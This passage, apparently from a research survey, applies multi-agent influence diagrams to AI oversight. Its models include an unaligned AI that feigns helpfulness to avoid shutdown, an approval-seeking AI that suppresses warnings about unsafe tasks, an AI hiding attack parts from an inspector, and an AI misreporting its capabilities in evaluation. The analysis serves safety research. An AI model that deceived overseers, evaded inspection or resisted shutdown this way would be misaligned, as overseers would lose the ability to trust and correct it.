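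An auditor who only observes play can't tell these equilibria apart, because any log of reports and approvals, however long, is equally likely with either overseer. In the original report game, by contrast, a log of the overseer's decisions was evidence about her rule.

The difference matters if, for example, the developers update the AI and the new version warns about some unsafe tasks. As long as the overseer remains permissive, the warnings don't reduce the AI's payoff, so further training on approvals won't tend to remove them. If the overseer is wary, each warning reduces the AI's payoff by 1, and training will tend to remove the warnings.

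To find out which kind of overseer she is, an auditor could read her written procedures or ask her what she would do. The auditor could also change some "ok" reports to warnings before they reach her. If she blocks after a warning with probability 0.2, the chance that she approves 14 planted warnings in a row is 0.8¹⁴, or about 0.04. Fourteen approvals would therefore be fairly strong evidence that her probability of blocking after a warning is below 0.2.

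This test works only if the overseer doesn't know about it. If she knows that the auditor is planting warnings on random tasks, and the AI never warns, then a task with a warning is unsafe with probability 0.3, like any other task. Her best response is to approve it, so the equilibrium with a wary overseer disappears. By announcing the test, the auditor would remove the control incentive that the test was meant to detect.

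A small reward for accuracy has the opposite effect. Suppose the AI also gets a bonus k, between 0 and 1, for each accurate report. It would now report truthfully to a permissive overseer. But every warning would then mean that the task was unsafe, so she would start to block after warnings, and the permissive equilibrium disappears. In the equilibria that remain, the AI sends the same report every time, and she would block after the other report with a probability of at least k. The AI's reports still tell her nothing, and it now has an instrumental control incentive in every equilibrium. To get honest reports, the developers would have to make the bonus at least as large as the value of an approval.

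### Incentives to deceive

Ward, Toni and Belardinelli (2022), in *A Causal Perspective on AI Deception in Games*, define deception without referring to beliefs or intentions, which are hard to attribute to an AI. They use MAIDs with numbers filled in, which they call multi-agent influence models. At a given Nash equilibrium, they define three incentives, each of which builds on the one before:

- The AI has an incentive to influence a variable if it has some policy, other than a best response, that would change the variable. The change must occur whichever best responses the other agents then choose.
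- The AI has an incentive to signal a fact to a human if it has an incentive to influence her decision, but would have no such incentive at any equilibrium if she could observe the fact herself.
- The AI has an incentive to deceive her about the fact if it has an incentive to signal it, and she would decide differently, given the AI's current policy, if she could observe it.

"Signalling" here includes hiding a fact. The influence condition also differs from the fixed-policy reading, because the human adapts to the AI's alternative policy.

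Their main example is a shutdown game, separate from Carey's, in which an AI is aligned or unaligned with equal probability. The AI knows which it is and chooses whether to help humans. The human sees only this choice, then shuts the AI down or lets it run. She gets 1 if she shuts down an unaligned AI or lets an aligned one run, and −1 otherwise. The AI gets 10 if it keeps running and −10 if she shuts it down. It also gets 1 if it helps when aligned or refuses when unaligned, and −1 otherwise.

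At the equilibrium that Ward and colleagues analyse, the AI always helps, and the human would shut down any AI that didn't. An unaligned AI gets 10 − 1 = 9 by helping and −10 + 1 = −9 by refusing. If the AI helped only when it was aligned, the human would shut it down half the time, so it has an incentive to influence her decision. If she could see whether the AI was aligned, she would shut down every unaligned AI and no aligned ones, whatever they did. The AI would then have no influence over her decisions, and they would differ from her decisions at the equilibrium, so it has an incentive to deceive her. It also has an instrumental control incentive on her decision, because being shut down lowers its payoff by 20.

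### Deception as a side effect

Under these definitions, an AI can also have an incentive to deceive when it gains nothing from the human's mistake. Ward and colleagues adapt an example from Paul Christiano in which an AI knows whether a diamond is in a vault. The AI can say plainly whether it is there or give precise coordinates that the human can't interpret, and its designers reward it only for giving the coordinates. The human then guesses whether the diamond is there and gets a payoff of 1 if she is right. In the model, the coordinates look the same to her wherever the diamond is.

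At every equilibrium, the AI gives the coordinates and the overseer has to guess. She would decide differently if the AI told her plainly or if she saw the diamond herself, so the AI has an incentive to deceive her. But it has no instrumental control incentive on her guess, because nothing she does affects its payoff. It leaves her uninformed only because its designers reward it for giving the coordinates.

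Carey's broader concept of an impact incentive covers an agent's influence on a variable whether that influence serves the agent's utility or is only a side effect. Ward and colleagues suggest that future work could draw a related distinction, counting deception as intentional if the influence comes from a control incentive and unintentional if it is a side effect.

### Withholding a report that the AI has not seen

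In another example from Ward and colleagues, an AI can deceive a human about something the AI itself doesn't know. An intelligence report predicts whether another country is about to launch a nuclear attack. The AI hasn't read the report but can pass it on or withhold it. The human then decides whether to launch a strike. She gets 1 if she launches when the report predicts an attack or holds back when it doesn't, and −1 otherwise. The AI gets 1 if she doesn't launch and −1 if she does.

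If the report is more likely than not to predict an attack, the overseer would launch without seeing it. Ward and colleagues find an equilibrium in which the AI passes the report on, because seeing it will sometimes lead her not to launch. The AI then has an incentive to signal but not to deceive. If the report is less likely than not to predict an attack, they conclude that the AI withholds it and has an incentive to deceive her at every equilibrium.

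This last conclusion doesn't hold for every Nash equilibrium, because the plain definition doesn't restrict what she would do in off-path contexts. The table lists three equilibria when the report predicts an attack with probability 0.3.

| What the AI does | What the human would do off-path | Incentive to deceive | Control incentive on her decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Withholds the report | Act on the report if she saw it | Yes | Yes |
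| Withholds the report | Never launch, whatever the report predicted | No | No |
| Passes the report on | Launch if no report arrived | No | Yes |

If she would never launch, no matter what she saw, every AI policy gets 1. Every policy is then a best response, so the AI can't meet the condition for an incentive to influence. If she would launch when no report arrived, the AI gets 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4 by passing the report on and −1 by withholding it. The AI therefore passes it on and she acts on it, so there is no deception. Launching because of a missing report would be a poor choice for her when an attack is unlikely, and Ward and colleagues plan to use refinements to narrow down the equilibria.

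The same problem arises with the approval-seeking AI. It has no incentive to deceive a permissive overseer, because every policy gets it full approval, but it does have an incentive to deceive a wary one, because truthful reports would change her decisions and lose it approvals. In both cases, it reports "ok" about every unsafe task. An auditor who wants to catch any false report would do better to compare the reports with the facts than to look for an incentive to deceive.

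### Truthful policies

Ward and colleagues call a policy truthful about a fact if it always leads the human to act as though she had observed the fact, whichever best response she chooses. They prove that in a two-player game, an AI with an incentive to signal a fact has an incentive to deceive exactly when its policy is not truthful. Nobody can have an incentive to signal a fact to someone who already observes it before each of her decisions.

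They also state a theorem that the human does best when the AI is truthful about a fact, provided that the AI affects her payoff only through her decision. The theorem also requires that the AI has nothing else worth telling her. Suppose the AI can send only one bit, to report on either a minor fault or a major one. A policy that is truthful about the minor fault would leave her worse off than one that reported the major fault instead. The proof doesn't cover this case because it compares her payoffs with and without observing the fact under a single AI policy, not her payoffs under different policies.

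### Influence with a shared goal

In the cooperative inverse reinforcement learning example from Hammond and colleagues, the human and the robot share a reward, but only the robot's last decision remains, so the robot cannot influence a later human decision. We can examine whether such influence would be harmful by constructing a small game in which the human acts after the robot.

Suppose an update has broken some software. The overseer wants to roll the update back (probability 0.6) or to patch it (probability 0.4), and only she knows which. She tells the AI what she wants, and it prepares a rollback or a patch. She looks at the result, then either releases it or discards it and does the job by hand. She and the AI each get a payoff of 1 if she releases the fix she wanted, 0.5 if she does the job by hand, and 0 if she releases the wrong fix.

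In one equilibrium, the overseer asks for the fix she wants, the AI prepares it, and she would discard the wrong fix. Both get a payoff of 1. The AI has a response incentive on her instruction because, if it ignored the instruction, its best option would be to prepare a rollback every time, for an expected payoff of 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.8. It also has an instrumental control incentive on her final decision. If she reacted to the right fix as she would to the wrong one, she would discard it and do the job by hand, and both would get 0.5.

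This influence doesn't harm her. The AI's policy is a best response to hers and they share a payoff, so no other AI policy would be better for her while she keeps her own. The same is true at every equilibrium of a game with a shared payoff, but an equilibrium need not be the best one. If the AI always prepared a rollback and she always asked for one, both would get 0.8, and neither could do better by changing policy alone.

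The argument also assumes that the AI can't change what she wants. Suppose patches fail 20% of the time, and a failed patch is worth nothing. Both then get 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.8 = 0.92 at the good equilibrium. If the AI could talk her into wanting a rollback every time, and the reward depended on her new preference, both would get 1, but she would get only 0.6 by her original preferences. To remove this incentive, the designers would have to base the reward on the preferences she had before the AI influenced them, as in the redesign of the content-recommendation system.

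### Is a control incentive a wish to manipulate?

An AI can have an instrumental control incentive on a person's decision without trying to manipulate her. For example, an AI that warns its overseer about a danger has this incentive, because its payoff depends on her reaction to the warning. We can distinguish such a warning from manipulation by asking what her payoff would be if the AI chose its policy for her benefit while she kept her own policy. The last row of the table assumes that the human would believe a plain statement about the diamond.

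| Equilibrium | Control incentive on her decision | Her payoff now | Her payoff if the AI served her |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original report game, truthful | Yes | 1 | 1 |
| Approval-seeking AI, wary overseer | Yes | 0.7 | 1 |
| Approval-seeking AI, permissive overseer | No | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Diamond in the vault | No | 0.5 | 1 |

Whether the AI has a control incentive therefore doesn't determine whether its choice harms the overseer. The incentive is still worth checking for, because an AI that can get its highest payoff only by changing her decision must have a control incentive on that decision. Removing the incentive would take away this reason to mislead her, but it wouldn't prevent the kind of side effect that occurs in the vault, and it could also take away the AI's reason to warn her.

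### Four reasoning patterns

Earlier research studied, more generally, what a game's graph must contain for an agent to care about its decision. An agent cares if, for some combination of observations, two of its actions give it different expected utilities when the other agents' strategies are held fixed. *On the Reasoning Patterns of Agents in Games* (Pfeffer and Gal, 2007) identified four patterns of paths that can give an agent a reason to care. The table applies the informal descriptions of these patterns in *Identifying reasoning patterns in games* (Antos and Pfeffer, 2008) to an AI and its overseer, and adds the incentives each pattern can involve.

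| Pattern | How the AI's decision affects its payoff | Example | Possible incentives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct effect | Without going through anyone else's decision | Doing a small part of the job when the overseer can't see its progress | None on her decision |
| Manipulation | By changing what is best for the overseer, who reacts | Doing a large part so that she lets the job continue | Control incentive on her decision |
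| Signalling | By telling her a fact that matters to both | Warning about an unsafe task in the original report game | Response incentive on the fact, control incentive on her decision |
| Revealing or denying | By determining whether she sees a fact | Withholding the intelligence report | Control incentives on what she sees and on her decision |

An employer who offers a bonus for good work is using "manipulation" in this sense, because the bonus changes what is best for the employee. The term does not imply trickery. Every pattern except direct effect includes a directed path from the AI's decision through the overseer's decision to the AI's payoff. The graphical criterion for an instrumental control incentive requires this path.

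Pfeffer and Gal's result assumes that agents use "well-distinguishing" strategies, meaning that they ignore information irrelevant to their decision. Under this assumption, an agent that cares about its decision always has at least one of the four patterns. They also prove that if a pattern is present, the agent cares about its decision for some choice of numbers. A game always has at least one Nash equilibrium in well-distinguishing strategies, but it may also have equilibria in other strategies.

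*Using Reasoning Patterns to Simplify Games* (Antos and Pfeffer, 2008) gives an example of what the assumption leaves out. A card is high, middle or low, with equal probability. Players A and C see it and can each tell player B what it is, truthfully or not. B gets $30 for guessing the card correctly. A gets $10 if B guesses high, $5 for middle and $1 for low, whatever the card is. C gets $30 if its own choice of high, middle or low differs from B's guess.

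A has none of the four patterns, because the card doesn't affect A's payoff. Antos and Pfeffer's algorithm therefore treats A's report as random. In the simplified game, B ignores what the others report, and all three choose at random. On average, A gets $5.33, B gets $10 and C gets $20. But the original game also has an equilibrium in which A always reports a high card, B believes it and C chooses middle or low. A and B get $10 each and C gets $30. (These figures follow from the stated payoffs, although the paper has different ones for A in the simplified game and for C in the original.) In this equilibrium A cares what it reports, because if it reported a middle card, B would believe it and A would get only $5.

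Like A, the approval-seeking AI has none of the four patterns, because its payoff depends on the overseer's decision but not on whether the task is safe. If we replaced its reports with random ones, the overseer would approve everything. This simplification keeps an equilibrium with a permissive overseer, where the AI has no control incentive. It loses the equilibrium with a wary overseer, where the AI does have a control incentive.

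*Reasoning Patterns in Bayesian Games* (Antos and Pfeffer, 2011) extends the patterns to games in which players may disagree about what game they are playing. In its example, members of an intelligence agency collect information and pass it to their superiors, but two members may be working against the agency. An analyst who doesn't know anyone's exact payoffs can still use the patterns to identify which members are more likely to be working against the agency and what information they might falsify. An overseer could use the same approach on a chain of AI agents to decide whose reports to check first. Not checking agents that have no pattern would be riskier, because player A has no pattern and can still gain from a false report.

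## Which equilibria an incentive claim ranges over

Whether the approval-seeking AI has a control incentive depends on how its overseer would respond to a warning the AI never sends. The definition of Nash equilibrium leaves that response open. Stricter definitions, called refinements, rule out some Nash equilibria, so adopting one may change whether a claim about incentives is true.

Discarding equilibria can make a claim that some equilibrium has a property false by removing the only examples, or make a claim that every equilibrium has it true by removing the only counterexamples. If an AI lacks an incentive in every Nash equilibrium, it also lacks that incentive in every refined one. The reverse doesn't follow, so a proof that covers only refined equilibria doesn't rule out the incentive if the agents play a different Nash equilibrium.

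### Subgame perfection in a diagram

A subgame is a part of a game that agents can solve without knowing the rules used elsewhere. To find one in a diagram, the analyst chooses a set of nodes that meets two conditions. The set must contain every variable whose decision rule or parameters could change the best choice at any decision in the set. It must also contain every node on a directed path between two of its members. The analyst then fixes the variables outside the set at particular values. The subgame is feasible if some policy profile can produce those values.

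A subgame-perfect equilibrium is a policy profile that is a Nash equilibrium in every feasible subgame. In 2021, Hammond and colleagues illustrated this with two self-driving taxis. The first taxi parks outside an expensive hotel or a cheap one, and the second sees its choice before parking. The table gives the first taxi's payoff, then the second's.

| | Second taxi at expensive hotel | Second taxi at cheap hotel |
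|---|---|---|
| First taxi at expensive hotel | 2, 2 | 5, 3 |
| First taxi at cheap hotel | 3, 5 | 1, 1 |

If neither taxi randomises, there are three Nash equilibria. In one, the first taxi takes the expensive hotel and the second would always choose whichever hotel the first did not. In another, the second taxi would always choose the expensive hotel, so the first takes the cheap one. In the last, the second taxi would always choose the cheap hotel, so the first takes the expensive one. Only the first equilibrium is subgame perfect, because the other two rely on the second taxi making a choice that would lower its own payoff. It would get 2 instead of 3 by joining the first taxi at the expensive hotel, and 1 instead of 5 by joining it at the cheap one.

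The first taxi has an instrumental control incentive on the second taxi's choice only in the subgame-perfect equilibrium. There, if the second taxi reacted as though the first had gone to the cheap hotel, both would end up at the expensive one and the first would get 2 instead of 5. In the other two Nash equilibria, the second taxi ignores what the first does. So the first taxi has this incentive in every subgame-perfect equilibrium but not in every Nash equilibrium.

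### Why a diagram can have more subgames than a game tree

In a game tree, a subgame starts at a single point and contains everything that follows. If an agent can't tell two situations apart, a subgame must include both or neither. As a result, parts of the game that the agents could solve separately may not count as subgames.

Hammond and colleagues show this with a variant of the job market game in which the firm cares whether an applicant studied but not whether the applicant is hard-working. Suppose the firm gains 3 by hiring a graduate, loses 2 by hiring a non-graduate and gets nothing if it hires nobody. These payoffs are invented, but the worker's are the same as before. In one Nash equilibrium, nobody studies and the hiring system would refuse everyone, including graduates. The firm loses nothing by refusing graduates because none apply, and workers have no reason to study because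 they would be refused anyway.

The tree begins with the worker's temperament, which the hiring system can't see. Because the system can't tell a hard-working graduate from a lazy one, the tree has no subgame smaller than the whole game. Every Nash equilibrium is therefore subgame perfect, including this one.

The diagram has no arrow from temperament to the firm's payoff. Once the system sees the worker's education, neither the worker's temperament nor the worker's rule can change its best choice, so the hiring decision and the firm's payoff form a subgame for each level of education. In the subgame for graduates, hiring gives the firm 3 and refusing gives it 0. Subgame perfection in the diagram therefore requires the system to hire graduates and reject non-graduates. Every worker then studies, and hard-working workers get 4 while lazy ones get 3.

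Every subgame of a tree has a counterpart in the equivalent diagram, but the diagram may have additional subgames. Hammond and colleagues conclude that every subgame-perfect equilibrium of the diagram is also one of the tree, and that the tree may have more. An analyst who converts a model from one form to the other can therefore change what is true "in every subgame-perfect equilibrium" without changing the game. The difference matters for an overseer if she can observe everything she cares about, such as whether the AI attached the required tests. Her threat to reject work that meets her own standard is then not credible, even if she can't see how the AI produced the work.

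### An off-switch example

A small version of the off-switch game shows how subgame perfection can help oversight. An AI is considering an action that is worth 3 with probability 0.6 and −2 with probability 0.4. Only the human can see which value it has. The AI can act at once, ask her first, or switch itself off. If it asks, she allows the action or blocks it. Both agents receive the action's value if it is taken, and 0 if the human blocks it or the AI switches itself off.

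If the AI acts immediately, the expected payoff is 0.6 × 3 − 0.4 × 2 = 1.0. If it asks a human who allows only good actions, the expected payoff is 0.6 × 3 = 1.8. There is an equilibrium in which the AI asks and the human allows only good actions.

In another Nash equilibrium, the human would allow everything if asked, and the AI acts without asking. Asking would also give the AI 1.0, so it gains nothing by doing so. Since the AI never asks, the human loses nothing by having a rule that allows everything. The table compares the two equilibria under the fixed-policy reading.

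| | AI asks, human discriminates | AI acts, human would allow everything |
|---|---|---|
| Expected payoff to both | 1.8 | 1.0 |
| AI's gain from asking instead of acting | 0.8 | 0 |
| AI's value of information about the action | 0 | 0.8 |
| Human's response incentive on the action's worth | Yes | No |
| Subgame perfect | Yes | No |

The value of information to the AI depends on how the human plays. If the human is careless, an AI that knew the action's worth could switch itself off whenever the action was harmful, which would raise the payoff from 1.0 to 1.8. A discriminating human already achieves the same result, so the AI would gain nothing from knowing the action's worth.

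When the AI asks, the human sees both the request and the action's worth, so her decision and the payoff form a subgame. If the action is harmful, she gets −2 by allowing it and 0 by blocking it. Subgame perfection therefore removes the careless equilibrium and leaves only the one in which the AI asks. The claim "the human has a response incentive on the action's worth in every equilibrium" then becomes true, and "the AI would gain from knowing the action's worth in some equilibrium" becomes false.

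This conclusion depends on how easily she can check. Suppose she learns the action's worth only by inspecting it, which lowers both their payoffs by c. When asked, she expects 1.8 − c from inspecting and 1.0 from allowing the action unseen. If c is greater than 0.8, allowing everything is her best choice, and the careless equilibrium is subgame perfect after all. An analyst who leaves c out of the model could wrongly discard the equilibrium that a busy overseer is most likely to play.

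### Trembling hands and the approval-seeking AI

Subgame perfection rules out neither the permissive nor the wary equilibrium in the game with the approval-seeking AI. The overseer sees the AI's report but cares about the task's safety, and what she can infer about safety from a report depends on the AI's rule. The AI's best report also depends on her rule. Any subgame that contains one of their decisions must therefore contain the other decision and the task's safety, so no smaller part of the game can be solved separately.

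Trembling-hand perfection is a refinement that can handle such cases because it makes every observation possible. To model mistakes, the analyst requires each agent to choose every action with at least some small probability in every context, and finds a Nash equilibrium of this perturbed game. The analyst then shrinks the minimum probabilities towards zero. A policy profile is trembling-hand perfect if it is the limit of such equilibria for at least one way of shrinking these probabilities.

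An example from Hammond and colleagues shows that trembling-hand perfection may rule out the equilibrium that is better for everyone. Two security agencies decide at the same time whether to launch a cyber-attack on each other. Each loses 2 if both attack, 4 if only the other attacks, and nothing if the other holds back. Mutual attack and mutual restraint are both Nash equilibria. But if the other agency attacks by mistake with a small probability ε, an agency loses 4ε on average by holding back and only 2ε by attacking. So mutual attack, in which each agency loses 2, is the only trembling-hand-perfect equilibrium.

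Both of the approval-seeking AI's equilibria pass this test too. Suppose the AI sends warnings by mistake at the same rate for safe and unsafe tasks. A task with a warning is then unsafe with probability 0.3, so the overseer approves it, as in the permissive equilibrium. If the AI's mistakes are three times as common for unsafe tasks, the probability is 0.9/(0.9 + 0.7), or about 0.56, so she blocks the task, as in the wary equilibrium. In both cases, the AI does best by sending as few warnings as it can, as long as the overseer's mistaken blocks are slightly more common after a warning.

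The definition accepts any pattern of mistakes, so it gives no basis for choosing between these two, but evidence about the AI could provide one. Stray warnings caused by random formatting faults would give the overseer no information, whereas warnings left over from earlier training in honest reporting would be more common on unsafe tasks. The original report game has the same limitation, because the equilibrium in which the overseer always approves survives both refinements, for example if all mistakes are equally likely whatever the agents see.

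### When there is no equilibrium

A claim about every equilibrium is vacuously true if the game has none. A game can lack an equilibrium when an agent forgets something it needs and has to randomise separately at each decision.

Hammond and colleagues give an example in which one agent makes two decisions, forgetting the first before making the second, and loses 2 if they don't match. A red-team exercise can have the same structure. An AI plants an attack in two parts, each in module 1 or module 2, and doesn't remember where it put the first part when it places the second. The overseer inspects one module. If both parts are in the same module, the AI gets −1 if she inspects that module and 1 if she inspects the other. If the parts are in different modules, the AI gets −2. The overseer's payoff is the negative of the AI's.

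There is no equilibrium in which the AI is predictable. If it always put both parts of the attack in module 1, the overseer would inspect module 1, and the AI would do better to use module 2. If it always split the attack, it would do better to keep the parts together. There is also no equilibrium in which the overseer is predictable, because the AI would always use the module she leaves alone, and she would then want to switch.

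So she must randomise, which she will do only if both modules are equally good for her to inspect. Let p be the probability that the AI uses module 1 in the first step, and q the probability that it does so in the second. She is indifferent if the whole attack is in module 1 as often as in module 2:

pq = (1 − p)(1 − q), which gives p + q = 1.

The AI then splits the attack with probability p² + (1 − p)², which is at least 1/2. Its gains and losses from unsplit attacks cancel, so its expected payoff is at most −1. But it could get at least 0 by always putting both parts in whichever module she inspects less often. Its policy is therefore not a best response, so no equilibrium exists.

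This game has no equilibria, so it is vacuously true both that the AI splits the attack in every equilibrium and that it does so in none. An overseer can't learn anything from either statement about what the AI will do.

### Sufficient recall and shared randomness

The relevance graph is the part of the mechanised graph that shows what an agent must know to choose each rule. It can be used to identify games in which this problem can't arise. An agent has sufficient recall if the arrows among its own rules form no cycle. In the red-team exercise, the best module for each step depends on the rule for the other step, so the arrows form a cycle. An AI that remembered the first step could choose the best second step whatever rule it had followed earlier, which would break the cycle.

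Sufficient recall is weaker than perfect memory. An AI that forgets one task before starting an unrelated one still has sufficient recall, because the decision rule it uses for either task doesn't affect which rule is best for the other. Hammond and colleagues state that if every agent in a finite game has sufficient recall, the game has at least one Nash equilibrium and at least one subgame-perfect equilibrium, both with any randomisation done separately at each decision.

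When recall is insufficient, one remedy is to allow mixed policies, in which an agent randomly picks a complete deterministic plan before play begins. In the red-team exercise, the AI can toss one coin to choose a module and put both parts there. If the overseer also inspects each module half the time, both get 0 and neither can do better. A real AI can play this equilibrium only if both steps have access to the same random draw, such as a seed stored by the developers.

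Even with mixed policies, a subgame-perfect equilibrium may not exist. Hammond and colleagues extend their example with two more agents. The last agent sees a signal about the forgetful agent's first decision and gets a payoff that depends on the second. A mixed policy makes the two decisions match, so the signal is informative about the second, but how to read it depends on the third agent's choice, which the last agent doesn't see. The diagram treats the third agent's two options as separate subgames, because without a shared random draw the first decision would carry no information about the second. Subgame perfection would require the last agent to follow opposite rules in the two subgames, but it can follow only one rule.

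*On Imperfect Recall in Multi-Agent Influence Diagrams* (Fox, MacDermott and colleagues, 2023) also uses two types of correlated equilibrium for forgetful agents. In a standard correlated equilibrium, a mediator draws a policy profile at random and privately tells each agent its part, and no agent can gain by disobeying. The mediator lets agents coordinate their random choices when they could not do so on their own.

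The mediator can also introduce incentives. Suppose the two taxis must now choose at the same time. A mediator tosses a fair coin to decide which taxi to send to the expensive hotel and which to the cheap one. Each expects (5 + 3)/2 = 4 by obeying. A taxi that ignored its instruction could expect at most 3.5, by always choosing the expensive hotel. Each taxi therefore has a response incentive on a coin that affects no payoff directly and does not appear in the original diagram. Copies of an AI that share a random seed could have the same kind of incentive.

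Fox and colleagues also consider absent-minded agents, which *Imperfect-Recall Games* (2024) describes as unable to recall whether they have been in the same situation before. An AI that receives an identical prompt twice, with no record of the first, is in this position. Suppose it gets 0 if it stops at the first prompt, 4 if it stops at the second and 1 if it never stops. Michele Piccione and Ariel Rubinstein used these payoffs in 1997 for a driver who can't remember which exits he has passed. Under a deterministic rule, the AI gives the same answer both times and gets 0 or 1, so choosing among such rules at random can't average more than 1. If it instead randomizes separately at each prompt, continuing with probability 2/3, its expected payoff is (2/3 × 1/3 × 4) + (2/3 × 2/3 × 1) = 4/3. The optimal policies, and therefore the incentives, depend on the kind of randomness the analyst allows.

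A claim about all equilibria can also pass a computer check vacuously, because the software finds no equilibria to test. PyCID, the software library accompanying Hammond and colleagues' work, finds every equilibrium without randomisation, but finds randomised ones only in games with two agents. In one of their test games, agents in pairs each show heads or tails, and one wins if the coins match while the other wins if they differ, so every equilibrium requires randomisation. A program that checked a claim only against deterministic equilibria would report no counterexample in this game, even if the claim were false. Finding even one approximate equilibrium can be hard in large games, since the general problem is PPAD-complete and nobody knows an efficient method for solving it.

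### When the agents disagree about the game

*Higher-Order Belief in Incomplete Information MAIDs* lets agents disagree about the game they are playing. Its example is an AI evaluation. An AI has high capabilities with probability 0.1 and low capabilities otherwise. It reports them as high or low, and a human decides whether to deploy it. The human can see its true capabilities and is testing its honesty. She gets 1 if she deploys an AI that reported truthfully, −5 if she deploys one that lied and 0 if she doesn't deploy it. The AI gets 1 if she deploys it and −1 if she doesn't.

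The AI mistakenly believes that she is testing for dangerous capabilities and can see only its report. It thinks she gets a payoff of 1 for deploying an AI with low capabilities and −5 for deploying one with high capabilities. It also believes that she shares this view of the game. She knows that the AI believes all this.

An incomplete-information diagram represents the situation as a set of ordinary diagrams, each paired with the beliefs every agent would hold if that diagram were the true one. Most game theory assumes that such beliefs come from a common prior, a single starting distribution that the agents have updated on different evidence. No common prior fits this example, because the AI gives the true situation a probability of zero in every case. A common prior would have to do the same, but the human is certain of the true situation.

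The paper proves that a Nash equilibrium still exists if there are finitely many diagrams, variables take finitely many values and no agent forgets anything. In such an equilibrium, each agent's policy is a best response to the others' policies according to that agent's own beliefs about the game. The human's policy must therefore specify what she would do in the game the AI imagines, even though she knows she isn't playing it.

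Because she gives that game a probability of zero, any behaviour in it is optimal for her. If she would deploy only after a particular report, whether of low or high capabilities, the AI always gives that report. If she would decide at random, the AI is indifferent and has no control incentive on her decision. All of these cases are Nash equilibria, so the concept places almost no constraint on what this AI will report.

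The paper objects that the AI has no reason to expect random or perverse behaviour from someone it considers rational. It therefore proposes a different solution for agents who reason about one another to only a finite depth. At the lowest level, the analyst assumes a fixed policy for the other agent and computes a best response, then uses that response to solve the next level up. In the example, the AI thinks the human expects truthful reports. It concludes that she will deploy it only after a report of low capabilities, so it always reports low. The human anticipates this, checks the AI's true capabilities and deploys it only if the report was true.

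The AI expects a payoff of 1 from this policy. But the human refuses to deploy it whenever its capabilities are high, so it gets 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8. It would have got 1 by reporting truthfully. The table compares the AI's incentives in the two games, holding the human's policy fixed in each.

| | Game the AI believes in | Actual game |
|---|---|---|
| Human deploys the AI if | It reports low capabilities | Its report is true |
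| AI's best policy | Always report low | Report truthfully |
| AI's response incentive on its capabilities | No | Yes |
| AI's control incentive on deployment | Yes | Yes |

The AI acts on its incentives in the game it believes it is playing, against the human it expects to face. An analyst who examined only the actual game would conclude that the AI has an incentive to report truthfully, and would predict its behaviour wrongly.

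The solution also depends on the policy assumed at the lowest level. Suppose the AI thought that the human expected every report to be the opposite of the truth. It would then expect her to deploy it only after a report of high capabilities, so it would always report high. She would actually deploy it only 10% of the time. To apply the method to a real AI, the analyst needs evidence about both the AI's payoffs and what it thinks others expect of it.

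### Agents who are only approximately rational

People and trained AI systems rarely find exact best responses. In an ε-equilibrium, no agent can gain more than ε by changing only its own policy. Every Nash equilibrium is an ε-equilibrium, and other policy profiles may be too, so a claim about every ε-equilibrium is harder to satisfy than one about every Nash equilibrium.

A claim that holds in every Nash equilibrium can fail in an ε-equilibrium, even when ε is small. If the approval-seeking AI receives a small bonus k for each accurate report, the permissive profile is no longer a Nash equilibrium, and the AI has a control incentive in every Nash equilibrium that remains. But only 30% of its reports in the permissive profile are inaccurate, so it would gain 0.3k by reporting truthfully. With k = 0.1, the permissive profile is an ε-equilibrium for any ε of at least 0.03, and the AI has no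 control incentive in it. Training too coarse to correct a loss of 0.03 could leave the AI in that profile.

The analyst can apply the same tolerance to the incentive by asking whether every policy within ε of the best one responds to a variable. At the truthful equilibrium of the original report game, the AI loses 0.3 if it ignores the task's safety, so it has a response incentive when the tolerance is below 0.3 but not when it is 0.3 or more.

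If an analyst can estimate how often a person makes mistakes, it may be simpler to include the mistakes in the model. Suppose the human in the off-switch game gives the wrong answer with probability e, whether the action is good or harmful. Asking her is then worth 1.8(1 − e) − 0.8e = 1.8 − 2.6e. This exceeds the 1.0 from acting at once as long as e is below 0.8/2.6, or about 0.31. An AI that shares her goals would therefore defer to her even if she were wrong 30% of the time, but would act without asking if she were wrong a third of the time.

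## What the graph can and cannot establish in a game

Before deployment, an analyst rarely knows how often the overseer will make mistakes or which equilibrium the overseer and the AI will reach. Often the analyst has only a diagram of who sees what and which variables affect which payoffs. The diagram can be enough to show that an incentive is absent whatever the overseer does, but it is never enough to show that one is present. The analyst can also usually learn little from it about what happens once both sides adapt to a change.

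### Ruling out an incentive at every profile

The single-agent criteria carry over in three steps to a game between an AI that makes one decision and any number of other agents.

1. Fix a policy for every other agent. This turns their decision nodes into chance nodes and leaves the arrows as they were.
2. Remove the other agents' utility nodes. These have no children, so the rest of the diagram doesn't change. What remains is a single-agent diagram for the AI, with the same arrows as the game.
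3. Apply the single-agent criteria. Everitt and colleagues proved them sound for every choice of probabilities and payoffs, which includes the probabilities from the first step.

These steps don't require the other agents' policies to be best responses. So under the fixed-policy reading, if the criteria exclude an incentive, it is absent at every policy profile, equilibrium or not. The analyst doesn't have to find the equilibria, choose a refinement or assume that the overseer is rational.

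An instrumental control incentive needs a directed path from the AI's decision through the overseer's decision to the AI's payoff. Without the first half of the path, the AI can't influence the overseer's decision, and without the second half, that decision can't affect the AI's payoff. For example, if a safety officer scores an AI's work but the score has no effect on the AI's payoff, the AI has no control incentive on the score, however harsh, generous or erratic the officer is.

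The conclusion also covers an AI that is wrong or unsure about how its overseer behaves. If she makes a single decision, the AI's beliefs about her amount to some decision rule, perhaps an average of several, and the argument applies to that rule too. But the AI must have the right graph in mind. If it believes that its developers will use the officer's scores in later training, it sees a path from the score to its payoff that is missing from the analyst's graph.

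The other agents must also randomise separately at each decision. For example, suppose a morning inspector and an afternoon inspector each check one of two modules. An AI sees which module the morning inspector checks, then hides a fault in one of the two. It gets 0 if the afternoon inspector finds the fault and 1 if she checks the other module. The diagram has no arrow between the two inspections, so the criterion for value of information rules out any value in seeing the morning inspection. This is correct if each inspector tosses her own coin, because the AI then gets 1/2 on average whether or not it sees the morning inspection.

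Now suppose a single coin toss sets the rota for both inspectors, so they always check the same module. The AI gets 1 if it sees the morning inspection and 1/2 if it doesn't. The criterion appears to fail because the diagram leaves out the rota, which affects both inspections. Once the analyst adds the rota, the criterion permits the incentive. Hammond and colleagues make the same correction in their example of a game with no subgame-perfect equilibrium. They add a shared parent for two correlated decisions, which opens a path that the original graph lacks.

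If an AI makes several decisions, an analyst can fix the overseer's policy and the AI's other decision rules, then examine one decision at a time. If the AI has sufficient recall, the analyst can also assess its whole policy. Fixing only the overseer's policy then leaves a soluble single-agent diagram, and the value-of-information criterion that van Merwijk and colleagues studied applies to it.

### When the graph permits an incentive

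The criteria are also complete for a single agent, and a version of this holds in games.

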